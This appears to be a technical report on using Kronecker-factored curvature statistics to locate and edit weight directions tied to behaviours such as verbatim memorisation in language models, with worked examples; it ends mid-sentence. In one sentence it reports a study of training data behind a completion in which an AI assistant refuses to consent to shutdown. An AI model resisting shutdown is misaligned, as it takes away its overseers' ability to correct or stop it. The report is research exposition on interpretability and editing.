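# Locating and editing behaviour-linked weights in language models using curvature statistics

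## Weights, activations and loss curvature

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, most of them arranged in matrices. Curvature statistics estimate how much the model's outputs change, on average over some body of text, when the weights move in a given direction. Researchers use them to search for the parts of a model behind a particular behaviour, such as reciting training data, and to change those parts with as little effect as possible on everything else.

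### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. Each token enters as a vector, its embedding, and passes through a stack of blocks. A block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last block, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

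The stream has a fixed width d, from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that acts on it to match, would give exactly the same outputs. It therefore makes more sense to talk about directions in the stream than about its entries.

Early transformers had two matrices in each MLP layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions with three, and one of these, SwiGLU, caught on: *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. If x is the vector entering the layer, a SwiGLU layer computes

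h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

output = W_down h

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With m hidden units (neurons), the gate and up projections W_gate and W_up have shape m × d, and the down projection W_down has shape d × m. Papers that write vectors as rows, Shazeer's included, have these shapes the other way round. His test models had d = 768 and m = 2,048, which puts about 1.6 million weights in each matrix. Current models are far larger.

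Elhage and colleagues describe layers as "reading" from the residual stream and "writing" to it, by which they mean matrix multiplication and addition. For example, the outer product uvᵀ of two vectors u and v is a rank-one matrix that maps x to (v·x)u. The dot product measures how far x points along v, and the output always lies along u, so uvᵀ reads from v and writes to u. Every weight matrix is a sum of such rank-one matrices, and it reads strongly from some directions, weakly from others and perhaps not at all from the rest. If x changes only in a direction that the matrix does not read, the output stays the same. The gate and up projections read from the residual stream and write to the hidden units, and the down projection reads from the hidden units and writes back to the stream.

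### Behaviours and weight directions

For the purpose of editing, a behaviour is something one can measure. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measure recitation by giving a model the opening of a passage it has memorised, letting it continue with the most probable token at each step, and comparing the result with the real continuation. Strict accuracy is the share of exact matches. Loose accuracy also counts continuations whose edit distance from the original is at most a quarter of its length. Measuring other behaviours, such as agreeing with the user or answering in bullet points, also requires prompts and a scoring rule, and changing the scoring rule can change which edit looks best.

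A count of exact matches has no useful gradient because it jumps from one value to another as the weights change. Researchers who would otherwise measure a behaviour by such a count often use the log-probability of a chosen completion after a chosen prompt instead. This changes smoothly, so it can be differentiated with respect to every weight in the model.

People look for the source of a behaviour in several kinds of object that are easy to confuse. A single weight is one entry of a weight matrix. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In a gated layer, it consists of one row of W_gate, the same row of W_up and the matching column of W_down. An activation direction is a vector that describes the model's state while it processes text. It has d entries in the residual stream or m among the hidden units. A weight direction is a matrix D of the same shape as the weight matrix W. Moving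 along it means replacing W with W + tD for some number t, which changes the layer's output for an input x by tDx.

A weight direction is linked to a behaviour when moving the weights along it changes the behaviour's measure. Nearly any direction will do so a little, so the link is a matter of degree and is fairly judged against other directions of the same length. A useful direction for editing also leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. If a direction D in a weight matrix has rank one, D = uvᵀ, then moving the weights along it adds a multiple of u to the matrix's output, in proportion to the input's component along v. The edit depends on both vectors, because the same u paired with a different v would change the output in the same direction but in response to different inputs.

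### Three ways to change a behaviour

Weight editing means calculating a change to one or more weight matrices and adding it to them. The change may come from a constrained search or from a formula, such as one that splits a matrix into components and sets some of them to zero. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) lists correcting a fact, removing unsafe behaviour and personalising style among the uses of editing, all while leaving the rest of the model intact. The edited model has slightly different weights and needs no extra code to run.

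Fine-tuning continues training on examples of the wanted outputs. At each step the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss on those examples and moves the weights to reduce it. The overall direction of the weight change is the sum of these steps and is not chosen beforehand. In the variant called LoRA, the original matrix stays frozen and training adjusts only an added low-rank matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. The distinction between fine-tuning and editing is not sharp. For example, the editing method of Ikram and colleagues also follows gradients on examples, but removes from each gradient the part that would damage other abilities.

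Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. At some layer, extra code either adds a vector αs to the residual stream, where s is an activation direction and α sets the strength, or subtracts the stream's component along s. Switching the code off restores the original model. The layers that process the altered stream are nonlinear, so only running the model will show how the added vector affects the final text.

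### The curvature of the loss

For each token in a text, the loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Let L be the average loss on some fixed reference data, and let Δ be a small change to the weights, with all the matrices written out as one long vector. Then

ΔL ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each weight, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry (i, j) is the rate at which the slope in weight i changes as weight j moves. At a minimum of L the gradient is zero and only the quadratic term remains, so a step of length t along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λt². With λ = 100, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the same step raises it by only 0.00005, and it would take a step of 10 to raise it by 0.5. Real networks have a few sharp directions,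 where λ is large, and many flat ones, where it is small, which is why there is room to edit them.

Language models complicate this picture because their developers stop training well short of a minimum. The gradient is then not zero, and H can have negative eigenvalues, along which the quadratic term predicts that the loss will fall forever. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Write the logits as z, their derivatives with respect to the weights as the Jacobian J, and the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits as S. The Hessian splits exactly into

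H = E[JᵀSJ] + E[Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ]

where E is the average over the reference data and, inside it, L is the loss on a single prediction. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the first term. Dropping the other amounts to treating the logits as a linear function of the weights. Because the loss is convex in the logits, what remains never assigns negative curvature to any direction, as *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains. The dropped term vanishes when the model predicts every token perfectly. No model can do that on ordinary text, so for language models the Gauss-Newton matrix is always an approximation to the Hessian.

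The Fisher matrix starts from a different question: how much does the output distribution itself change, whatever the right answer was? Its definition is

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model's own p(y|x)

and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's output distributions before and after the change is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ. No linear term appears, since the divergence is already at its lowest value, zero, when Δ is zero. F therefore makes sense for a model at any stage of training.

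For language models, the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives the general condition, which is that the output distribution must belong to an exponential family with the network's outputs as its natural parameters. Softmax with cross-entropy loss meets this condition. The gradient of log p(y) with respect to the logits is e_y − p, where p is the vector of probabilities and e_y has a one in position y and zeros elsewhere. Averaging (e_y − p)(e_y − p)ᵀ over y drawn from p gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is S for this loss. Multiplying by Jᵀ on the left and J on the right then shows that the two definitions agree.

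The equality holds only under conditions that are easy to break in code. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that the loss on a sequence must be the sum over its tokens, not the usual mean, and that the labels must be sampled from the model even though the inputs are real text. Using the real next tokens as labels gives what machine-learning papers call the empirical Fisher. Despite its name, it is not an estimate of F, and Kunstner and colleagues show that in general it does not capture second-order information. They also note that others have used it when reimplementing K-FAC, so two papers that both report "Fisher" curvature may have computed different quantities.

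### What curvature leaves out

F depends only on the model and the reference text, and two weight directions with the same curvature can have entirely different effects on behaviour. If b is a smooth measure of a behaviour, a small weight change Δ alters b by about (∇b)ᵀΔ, which F does not determine. Curvature on general text estimates how much a weight change raises the loss on that text, but locating a behaviour requires a second signal that depends on the behaviour.

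Candidates include the gradient of b and a contrast between text that shows the behaviour and text that does not. Merullo and colleagues compare how strongly memorised and ordinary passages activate the same weight component C, using the ratio of the lengths of Cx for the two kinds of input.

Recitation comes closest to an exception. The loss for a single memorised passage is sharply curved, because a small disturbance to the right weights breaks the recitation, but the loss averaged over many texts is nearly flat in the same directions. A direction with curvature 100 for one text in ten thousand and zero for the others has an average curvature of 0.01, while a direction with curvature 1 for every text averages 1. Merullo and colleagues describe the idiosyncratic directions as largely cancelling in the average, but contributions to the Fisher matrix are never negative, so they are diluted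 rather than cancelled. Directions that hold rarely used material are therefore at the bottom of the curvature spectrum, and one can look for memorised text there without labels.

The method still uses some labels. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the same work from Goodfire, the company where it was done, says in a footnote that the researchers used a small set of known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how aggressively. Low curvature alone also does not show that a direction holds memorised text, because the direction might hold an obscure fact or nothing useful. A habit like agreeing with the user could show up across a wide range of conversations, so there is no obvious reason to expect it among the low-curvature directions.

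### From pruning to editing

The earliest work in this line didn't need a second signal, because it aimed only to delete the weights whose removal would raise the loss least. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) pruned a network that recognised handwritten digits. It kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, scored each weight w by ½hw², where h is the weight's diagonal entry, and removed the weights with the lowest scores. The predicted rise in loss matched the real one for about the first 800 deletions out of 2,578 parameters. After that the real loss rose faster than predicted, partly because the interactions between weights that the method ignored began to matter.

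Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, presented in 1992, used the full Hessian. The Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they tried, and scoring weights one at a time often led to removing the wrong ones. Their method adjusts all the remaining weights each time it deletes one. If the effect of changing one weight on the loss depends so heavily on the other weights, a direction in weight space is a better unit of analysis than a single weight, and later work on language models took this approach.

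The obstacle was the size of F, which would have about 2.5 trillion entries for just one of Shazeer's 768 × 2,048 matrices. Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015). K-FAC approximates each layer's block of F by the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. They built it as an optimiser, to speed up training by rescaling each gradient according to the curvature.

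In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, to estimate which training sequences most raise the probability of a given completion, such as one in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. Their estimate multiplies the gradient of the completion's log-probability by the inverse of the (slightly damped) Gauss-Newton matrix, and then by the gradient of each training sequence. The completion's gradient represents the behaviour, and the inverse matrix rescales that gradient according to the curvature of the loss. They applied this method to the MLP weights of models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest model in earlier influence-function work had 300 million.

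In 2025, Merullo and colleagues edited MLP matrices by using K-FAC to split them into components and deleting those with low curvature, with the aim of reducing recitation. In 2026, Ikram and colleagues instead kept the low-curvature directions and made their edits within them, mainly to change facts. Their method reduces the loss on a set of edit examples while keeping the loss on a separate reference set within a small tolerance of its old value. It uses K-FAC statistics from the reference set to find directions in which the weights can change with little effect on the reference loss.

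## Computing the curvature statistics of an MLP layer

K-FAC describes the curvature of the loss with respect to a weight matrix using two smaller matrices, one computed from the weight matrix's input vectors and the other from the gradients at its output. The derivation is short. The harder parts are its assumptions, which all fail to some degree in a transformer, and a few practical choices.

### From one gradient to two covariance matrices

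Let W be one of the matrices in an MLP layer, a its input vector, and s = Wa its output. We run the model on some text, sample a next token y from the model's predicted probabilities, and compute g, the gradient of log p(y) with respect to s. W_ij affects s only through the term W_ij a_j in s_i, so the derivative of log p(y) with respect to W_ij is g_i a_j. At a single token position, the gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the outer product g aᵀ.

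In a SwiGLU layer, a is the layer's input x for the gate and up projections, and the hidden vector h for the down projection. Backpropagation supplies the output gradients. If g_down is the gradient at the layer's output and δ = W_downᵀ g_down, then

g_up = δ ⊙ Swish(W_gate x)

g_gate = δ ⊙ (W_up x) ⊙ Swish′(W_gate x)

Now write the entries of W row by row as one long vector. The gradient becomes g ⊗ a, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first factor by the whole of the second. W's block of the Fisher matrix is

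F_W = E[(g ⊗ a)(g ⊗ a)ᵀ] = E[ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ]

K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

F_W ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ] = G ⊗ A

A 4,096 × 14,336 matrix, the size used in LLaMA-3-8B, has about 58.7 million weights, so its Fisher block has about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries. At four bytes each, they would take up almost 14 petabytes. Storing G and A instead of the full block takes 0.9 gigabytes, since together they have about 222 million entries.

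Notation varies between papers. Grosse and colleagues write A ⊗ S for what this report writes as G ⊗ A, while Merullo and colleagues also write G ⊗ A. Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, explain in a footnote that the order depends on whether one flattens the matrix by columns or by rows. If the matrix is square, mixing the two conventions in code scrambles the result without raising an error.

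### What the approximation assumes

For a weight direction D, the exact curvature within the block is the average of (gᵀDa)². If D = uvᵀ, this is the average of (g·u)²(v·a)². K-FAC instead multiplies the average of (g·u)² by the average of (v·a)², which is correct only if the two squares are uncorrelated.

Suppose that (v·a)² is 100 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest, and that the same holds for (g·u)². Each averages 1, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 1. The true curvature is 100 if the two are large on the same tokens and zero if they are large on different tokens. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that K-FAC cannot represent input patterns that produce high activations and large error signals together.

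K-FAC's assumption that inputs and gradients are independent fails by construction in a gated layer. The formula for g_up contains Swish(W_gate x), so the gradient at the up projection's output depends directly on its input. When a hidden unit's gate is nearly closed on a token, the unit gets almost no gradient from that token. This could matter particularly for memorised text. If a passage uses a rare input direction and a rare gradient direction together, K-FAC underestimates the curvature of that pair and places it lower in the spectrum. The error might even help an edit that targets the bottom of the spectrum, where memorised text is expected.

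K-FAC also ignores interactions between weight matrices. The full Fisher matrix has a block for every pair of matrices, and K-FAC keeps only the blocks that pair a matrix with itself. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) gives the usual justification that Martens and Grosse found a strong block-diagonal structure in the inverse of the Fisher matrix, even where the Fisher matrix itself had none. This supports using K-FAC for optimisers and influence functions, which use the inverse, but it is weaker support for edits that rank directions by the curvature itself. Changes to two matrices can be harmless separately but damaging together, and K-FAC drops the blocks needed to predict this. The gate and up projections are an obvious example, since the layer multiplies their outputs.

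The last assumption is that each token position can be treated as a separate example. A sequence of T tokens passes through the same W at every position, so its gradient is a sum of T outer products, and the square of that sum contains cross terms between positions. The usual version of K-FAC, which Eschenhagen and colleagues call K-FAC-expand, drops these cross terms. They show that this is exact for deep linear networks with a Gaussian likelihood, but not for transformers, even very simple ones, because attention makes one prediction depend on many positions. No attention follows the last block's MLP layer, so its cross terms average to zero if the labels are sampled independently. In earlier layers, the cross terms need not average to zero, because attention follows.

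Grosse and colleagues calculate how large the error can be. The second moment of the summed gradient is T times that of one position if the gradients at different positions are independent, and T² times if they are identical. With 512 tokens, the curvature of a direction could therefore be up to 512 times what the independent case predicts. They expect the correlation to vary by direction, with grammatical roles largely independent between tokens and the topic of a text correlated over long distances. This variation could change how directions rank by curvature, whereas a uniform error would not.

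Eschenhagen and colleagues also describe K-FAC-reduce, which sums the activations and the gradients over positions before taking outer products. It suits models that make one prediction per input, such as image classifiers. On a small GPT-2-style model it took 70% as long as K-FAC-expand, but K-FAC-expand was designed for models that make a prediction at every position, as language models do.

### Components and a two-by-two example

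If G has eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and A has eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, then each pair (uᵢ, vⱼ) gives an eigenvector of G ⊗ A with eigenvalue λᵢμⱼ. Reshaped to the size of W, this eigenvector is the rank-one matrix uᵢvⱼᵀ. These matrices are the curvature components. They are orthogonal to one another, and there are as many of them as there are weights, so any weight direction D is a sum Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, and its estimated curvature is Σ λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ².

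For a small example, let G have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and let A have eigenvalues 4 and 1, both in the standard basis:

G = [[1, 0], [0, 0.1]]

A = [[4, 0], [0, 1]]

Each component is then a single weight of a 2 × 2 matrix, and the curvatures are

[[4, 1], [0.4, 0.1]]

with rows for outputs and columns for inputs. They add up to 5.5, which is also the sum of G's eigenvalues times the sum of A's (1.1 × 5). Moving the top-left weight by 0.1 changes the output distribution by an estimated ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The same step in the bottom-right weight changes it by 0.0005.

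A component can have low curvature because its input is weaker on average, as with the top-right weight, or because its output has little effect on the predictions, as with the bottom-left weight, which reads the strong input. The product of the eigenvalues is low in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at λ and μ separately.

### EK-FAC

EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC and measures the curvature along each of them directly:

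Λᵢⱼ = E[(uᵢᵀ 𝒟W vⱼ)²]

𝒟W is the gradient with respect to W over a whole sequence, computed with sampled labels. This step does not require a and g to be independent.

The difference shows up in the example if inputs and gradients go together. Suppose that half of all tokens have the input (√8, 0) and a gradient of (±√2, 0), and the other half have the input (0, √2) and a gradient of (0, ±√0.2). G and A are exactly as before, so K-FAC still gives [[4, 1], [0.4, 0.1]]. The true curvatures, which EK-FAC recovers, are

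[[8, 0], [0, 0.2]]

The component K-FAC ranked second has no curvature, and the one it ranked last is now second. The total has also risen from 5.5 to 8.2.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) states that EK-FAC is never a worse approximation to the block than K-FAC, as measured by the Frobenius norm (the root of the summed squared errors). The correction also helps when G and A are computed as if tokens were independent. Grosse and colleagues compute them this way but estimate Λ from gradients summed over the whole sequence, which makes the curvature estimate along each component unbiased.

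EK-FAC rescales the components but does not rotate them, so, as Hong and colleagues point out, it cannot recover the block's true eigenvectors if these are not close to rank-one matrices. It also needs another pass over the data and an extra number for every weight. For the 4,096 × 14,336 matrix, the eigenvectors and Λ contain about 281 million numbers, 4.8 times as many as the matrix itself. To save memory on their largest models, Grosse and colleagues split each layer's statistics into smaller blocks.

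### Collecting the statistics

Merullo and colleagues give the most detailed published recipe for editing. They streamed about 20 million tokens from the training mixtures of OLMo-2, a family of language models with open training data, in sequences of 512 tokens. At every MLP projection they stored the inputs on the forward pass and the output gradients on the backward pass, leaving out the last position of each sequence. They then summed the outer products and divided by the number of positions. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an independent project to reproduce the work on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, gives a time of about two hours for 20 million tokens on an A100 GPU.

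Ikram and colleagues found that far less data can be enough. With statistics from as few as 100 samples of Wikipedia text, they edited facts while preserving the model's general abilities. The amount needed probably depends on whether a method uses the large or small eigenvalues. A is an average of one rank-one matrix per token position, so its rank cannot exceed the number of positions. For a down projection with 14,336 inputs, at least 14,336 positions are needed for every eigenvalue to be nonzero, and many more for the small ones to be reliable. With too few positions, some directions look flat only because the sample lacks inputs that use them. This is less of a problem for a method that only has to avoid the sharpest directions than for one that compares the flattest ones.

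The choice of text matters as well as the amount. A weight direction that the model uses only for programming will show low curvature when measured on encyclopedia articles, so an edit based on those statistics may remove it. The reference data should therefore cover every ability the edit is supposed to preserve.

The labels should be sampled from the model's predictions, as in the derivation above and as Merullo and colleagues do. Statistics computed from the real next tokens would have the same expected value only if the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the text.

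The scale of the loss is also easy to get wrong. If code averages the loss over 512 tokens instead of summing it, every entry of G shrinks by a factor of 512², or about 262,000. When all sequences have the same length, the ranking of components within a matrix stays the same. But a fixed damping constant becomes much larger relative to G, and λᵢμⱼ no longer predicts the change in the output distribution.

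Merullo and colleagues collected statistics for all three MLP projections, whereas Ikram and colleagues used five down projections. The gate and up projections of a layer have the same input, so they share one A. For a layer with the dimensions of LLaMA-3-8B, the statistics for all three projections then contain about 650 million numbers, or 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. All 32 layers would take about 83 gigabytes, several times the size of the model, which is a good reason to choose layers before collecting statistics.

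The use of K-FAC on attention layers is more disputed. *Steering by Influence* (2026) says that K-FAC is not defined for multi-head attention, because the query, key and value projections do not form a clear stack of linear maps. Eschenhagen and colleagues treated the same projections as linear layers that share their weights across positions, and trained a vision transformer with K-FAC. One can compute a G and an A for any linear map, but that leaves open how well their product describes the curvature of an attention matrix. Grosse and colleagues avoided this question by restricting themselves to the MLP weights, which make up most of a transformer's parameters.

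### Damping and very small eigenvalues

Some methods multiply a gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, which divides each component by its curvature. Components with almost no curvature then dominate the result, whether or not their eigenvalues are meaningful. Damping limits this problem by adding a constant to every eigenvalue before inverting. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's constant to 0.1 times the mean of that layer's EK-FAC eigenvalues.

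In the two-by-two example, the mean K-FAC eigenvalue is 1.375, so the same rule gives a damping constant of 0.1375. Without damping, the inverse scales the four components by 0.25, 1, 2.5 and 10. With damping, the factors are about 0.24, 0.88, 1.86 and 4.21, so the flattest component gets about 17 times the weight of the sharpest instead of 40 times. Damping in effect penalizes how far the weights move, and a larger constant brings the result closer to the plain gradient.

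A method that only ranks components does not need damping, since adding the same constant to every eigenvalue leaves their order unchanged. But damping would change each component's share of the total curvature, so a rule that keeps a fixed fraction of that total would select a different set of components.

Rounding errors affect the smallest eigenvalues most. Merullo and colleagues warn that theirs may be numerically unstable, which they say does not affect their edit but may affect other analyses. Eschenhagen and colleagues expect problems when inverting or decomposing matrices at low precision. Rounding also affects the running sums for G and A. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, adding 1 to a total of 256 leaves it unchanged. It is safer to accumulate G and A in 32-bit numbers and decompose them in 32 or 64 bits. Even in 32 bits, eigenvalues below about a ten-millionth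 of the largest are mostly rounding error, and some may come out negative.

### The diagonal Fisher

Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which is the average squared gradient of each weight, takes less compute. It requires one number per weight and no eigendecomposition. Some edits built from activation directions use this diagonal. Like EK-FAC, it measures curvature directly along a fixed set of directions, but each direction is a single weight.

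In the two-by-two example this costs nothing, because the components already are single weights. Now rotate the inputs by 45 degrees. A becomes [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]], which still has eigenvalues 4 and 1. If inputs and gradients are independent, the diagonal Fisher gives

[[2.5, 2.5], [0.25, 0.25]]

so the two inputs look equally important, and the difference between a curvature of 4 and one of 1 has disappeared. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so there is little reason to expect sharp and flat directions to line up with its coordinates. The hidden units of an MLP layer do have natural axes, because the gate acts on each of them separately, and the diagonal may lose less there.

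### How accurate the estimates are in transformers

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) notes that K-FAC, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian are identical for linear networks with a squared loss. Transformers are far from that case, and there seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that compares K-FAC or EK-FAC directly with a transformer's exact Gauss-Newton matrix.

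In the closest recent test, Hong and colleagues trained much smaller networks, multilayer perceptrons, on 1,797 8 × 8-pixel images of handwritten digits, where they could compute the exact Hessian. They replaced the Hessian with K-FAC one approximation at a time and measured how much error each step added when they used the approximate inverse. Going from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 35% to 70% of the total error and was the largest step in six of the eight set-ups. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix never accounted for more than 10%. In deeper networks, interactions between layers grew and the K-FAC eigenvectors differed more from the true ones, which EK-FAC cannot fix.

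Hong and colleagues also tested whether the errors mattered. They retrained networks about 5,000 times per set-up on different subsets of the data and compared the results with each approximation's predictions. Better approximations generally gave better predictions, and EK-FAC beat K-FAC. Hong and colleagues say the results may not carry over to larger models or to transformers. The depth trend is still worrying, because their deepest network had 8 layers and language models have dozens of blocks.

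Evidence from language models is indirect. Grosse and colleagues used a model with 810 million parameters to test how well different methods predict the effect of adding a training sequence, with a penalty for moving the weights far. EK-FAC's predictions correlated with the measured effects about as well as those of LiSSA, an iterative method that uses the Gauss-Newton matrix without factoring it, and both did better than plain gradients. This suggests that factoring loses little accuracy for this purpose, at least over the five queries compared. It doesn't show that each component's eigenvalue is accurate, because an influence score is a sum of contributions from millions of components.

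Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used K-FAC alone because, in their experience, the eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC did not clearly improve on it. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and tested whether influence scores could identify those sentences. Their finding differs from that of Hong and colleagues but does not necessarily contradict it. They applied K-FAC to compressed gradients and normalised the scores, and a ranking of sentences can stay the same when the curvature estimates behind it change.

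The evidence moderately supports using a coarse split between high and low curvature for editing, but gives much less support for relying on the exact order or values of components. On LeNet-5, a small image classifier, Ikram and colleagues found that both K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close to the Gauss-Newton matrix as guides for an edit. EK-FAC is the safer choice when there is enough compute for a second pass over the data, particularly if the method depends on comparing individual components.

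One can also check the estimates on the model at hand by moving the weights a small distance t along a component, measuring the average Kullback-Leibler divergence per token on held-out reference text, and comparing it with ½t²λᵢμⱼ. Testing a few dozen components from different parts of the spectrum would show whether and where the ranking fails. Very flat components need a larger step to produce a measurable change, and the quadratic approximation may not hold for a step that large.

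### Software

Several libraries compute these statistics. Sindlinger et al. used Bergson for all three influence methods they compared. DeepMind's KFAC-JAX is written for the JAX framework, and Eschenhagen et al. built their implementation on ASDL, a PyTorch package. The code from Merullo et al. and Ikram et al. is also public, and both codebases include the editing step.

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) is a tutorial that builds up the method with code for each stage. A deep linear network with a squared loss is a good first test of a new implementation. K-FAC is exact for each weight matrix in this network, so any difference from the true Gauss-Newton block beyond sampling noise must come from a bug, such as a transposed factor or a wrongly scaled loss.

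## Finding the part of the curvature spectrum a behaviour uses

Given G and A, one can sort a weight matrix's components from sharpest to flattest and check whether the model relies more on one part of that ordering for text that shows a behaviour than for other text. Merullo and colleagues did this with K-FAC, first for memorised text and then for four kinds of task.

### Comparing activation by band

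The test uses a set of inputs that shows the behaviour and a control set. For each set, it averages the activation strength, the length of Cx, over a band of components C, such as the flattest half. It then divides the behaviour's average by the control's. A ratio of 1.2 means the band responds 20% more strongly to the behaviour's inputs.

If C = uvᵀ and both vectors have length one, the length of Cx is |v·x|, which does not depend on u. Merullo and colleagues therefore project the inputs onto the eigenvectors of A alone, and use the eigenvalues of G only to help order them. Components with the same v but different u have identical activation strengths, even though their curvatures can be very different. The test can therefore show which input directions a behaviour uses, but not whether the layer's response to them affects the model's predictions.

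The ratio also rises in every band if the behaviour's input vectors are longer, so the difference in ratio between bands matters more than any one ratio. Ratios of 1.5 at both ends of the spectrum, for example, would not indicate that the behaviour uses one end more than the other.

### Memorised text in OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues collected memorised text from 112-token windows of OLMo-2's training data. They counted a window as memorised if the model's top prediction was correct for each of the last 48 tokens. Removing near-duplicates, such as template code, left 1,000 sequences.

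At the input to the layer 22 MLP of the 7-billion-parameter model, the bottom 50% of eigenvectors were 23.1% more active on memorised text than on clean text, while the top 10% were 26% more active on clean text. The memorised-to-clean activity ratio was therefore about 1.23 for the bottom 50% and 0.79 for the top 10%, so the first ratio was about 1.55 times the second. The ratio decreased from each band to the next between these two ends of the spectrum. Both kinds of text activate every band, so they differ only in how strongly they do so.

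Merullo and colleagues ran the same comparison on the singular vectors of the weight matrices, which require no data to compute. The singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size, each of which reads from one right singular vector. These vectors separated the two kinds of text strongly in the last layer, and around layer 20 in the gate projection only, but the differences did not follow the order of the bands. In the last layer, the top 10% responded 26% more to memorised text.

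The contrast was larger in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The classifier could learn those labels only by memorising them. In its last layer, the top 10% of curvature eigenvectors were more than twice as active on clean images as on memorised ones, while the singular vectors showed no such pattern. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, usually increased the contrast. The size of the contrast in one model may therefore be a poor guide to its size in another.

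A simpler explanation for part of the language-model result is that memorised passages are often unusual text, such as licences, web templates and lists. A is an average over general text, so its top eigenvectors are the directions in which general text is strongest. Almost any unusual text will tend to be weaker in those directions and stronger further down the spectrum, whether or not the model has memorised it. A better control would be text of the same kinds that the model never saw, such as similar pages published after its training data ended.

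### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Earlier work had linked memorisation to high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy measured the curvature of the loss around each training image and averaged it over training. These averages correlated with existing memorisation scores for popular image datasets. Merullo and colleagues instead found memorised text at the low-curvature end of the spectrum.

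The two findings differ partly because Garg and colleagues measured how sharply the loss responds to changes in the image, while K-FAC describes how it responds to changes in the weights. But they would be compatible even if both concerned weights because, as noted earlier, averaging over texts dilutes any direction that only a few texts use.

Suppose the reference data has 1,000 texts and the model has memorised ten of them. Every text depends on a shared weight direction d₀, with curvature 1. Each memorised text also depends on its own direction, with curvature 50.

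| Weight direction | Curvature for memorised text 1 | Curvature for an ordinary text | Average over all 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₀ (all texts) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d₁ (text 1 only) | 50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| d₂ (text 2 only) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Each memorised text has a total curvature of 51 when measured alone, compared with 1 for each of the other texts. When curvature is averaged over all the texts, however, each memorised text's private direction is twenty times flatter than the shared direction. Moving the weights by 0.2 along d₁, the private direction of text 1, raises the loss on that text by 1 but the average loss by only 0.001. The same step along the shared direction, d₀, raises the loss on every text by 0.02.

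The reversal depends on each memorised text using a different private direction. If all ten texts used the same direction, its average curvature would be 0.5, and with more than twenty such texts it would rank above d₀. If a passage appears many times in the reference data, the direction it uses could also move up the spectrum.

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier work in which memorised examples produced orthogonal activation patterns, and hence orthogonal directions in the Hessian. It adds that verbatim memorisation in language models may involve other mechanisms. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), using image classifiers small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, without K-FAC. They forced one network to memorise 500 images of random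 noise, and another to memorise wrong labels on 10% of its photographs.

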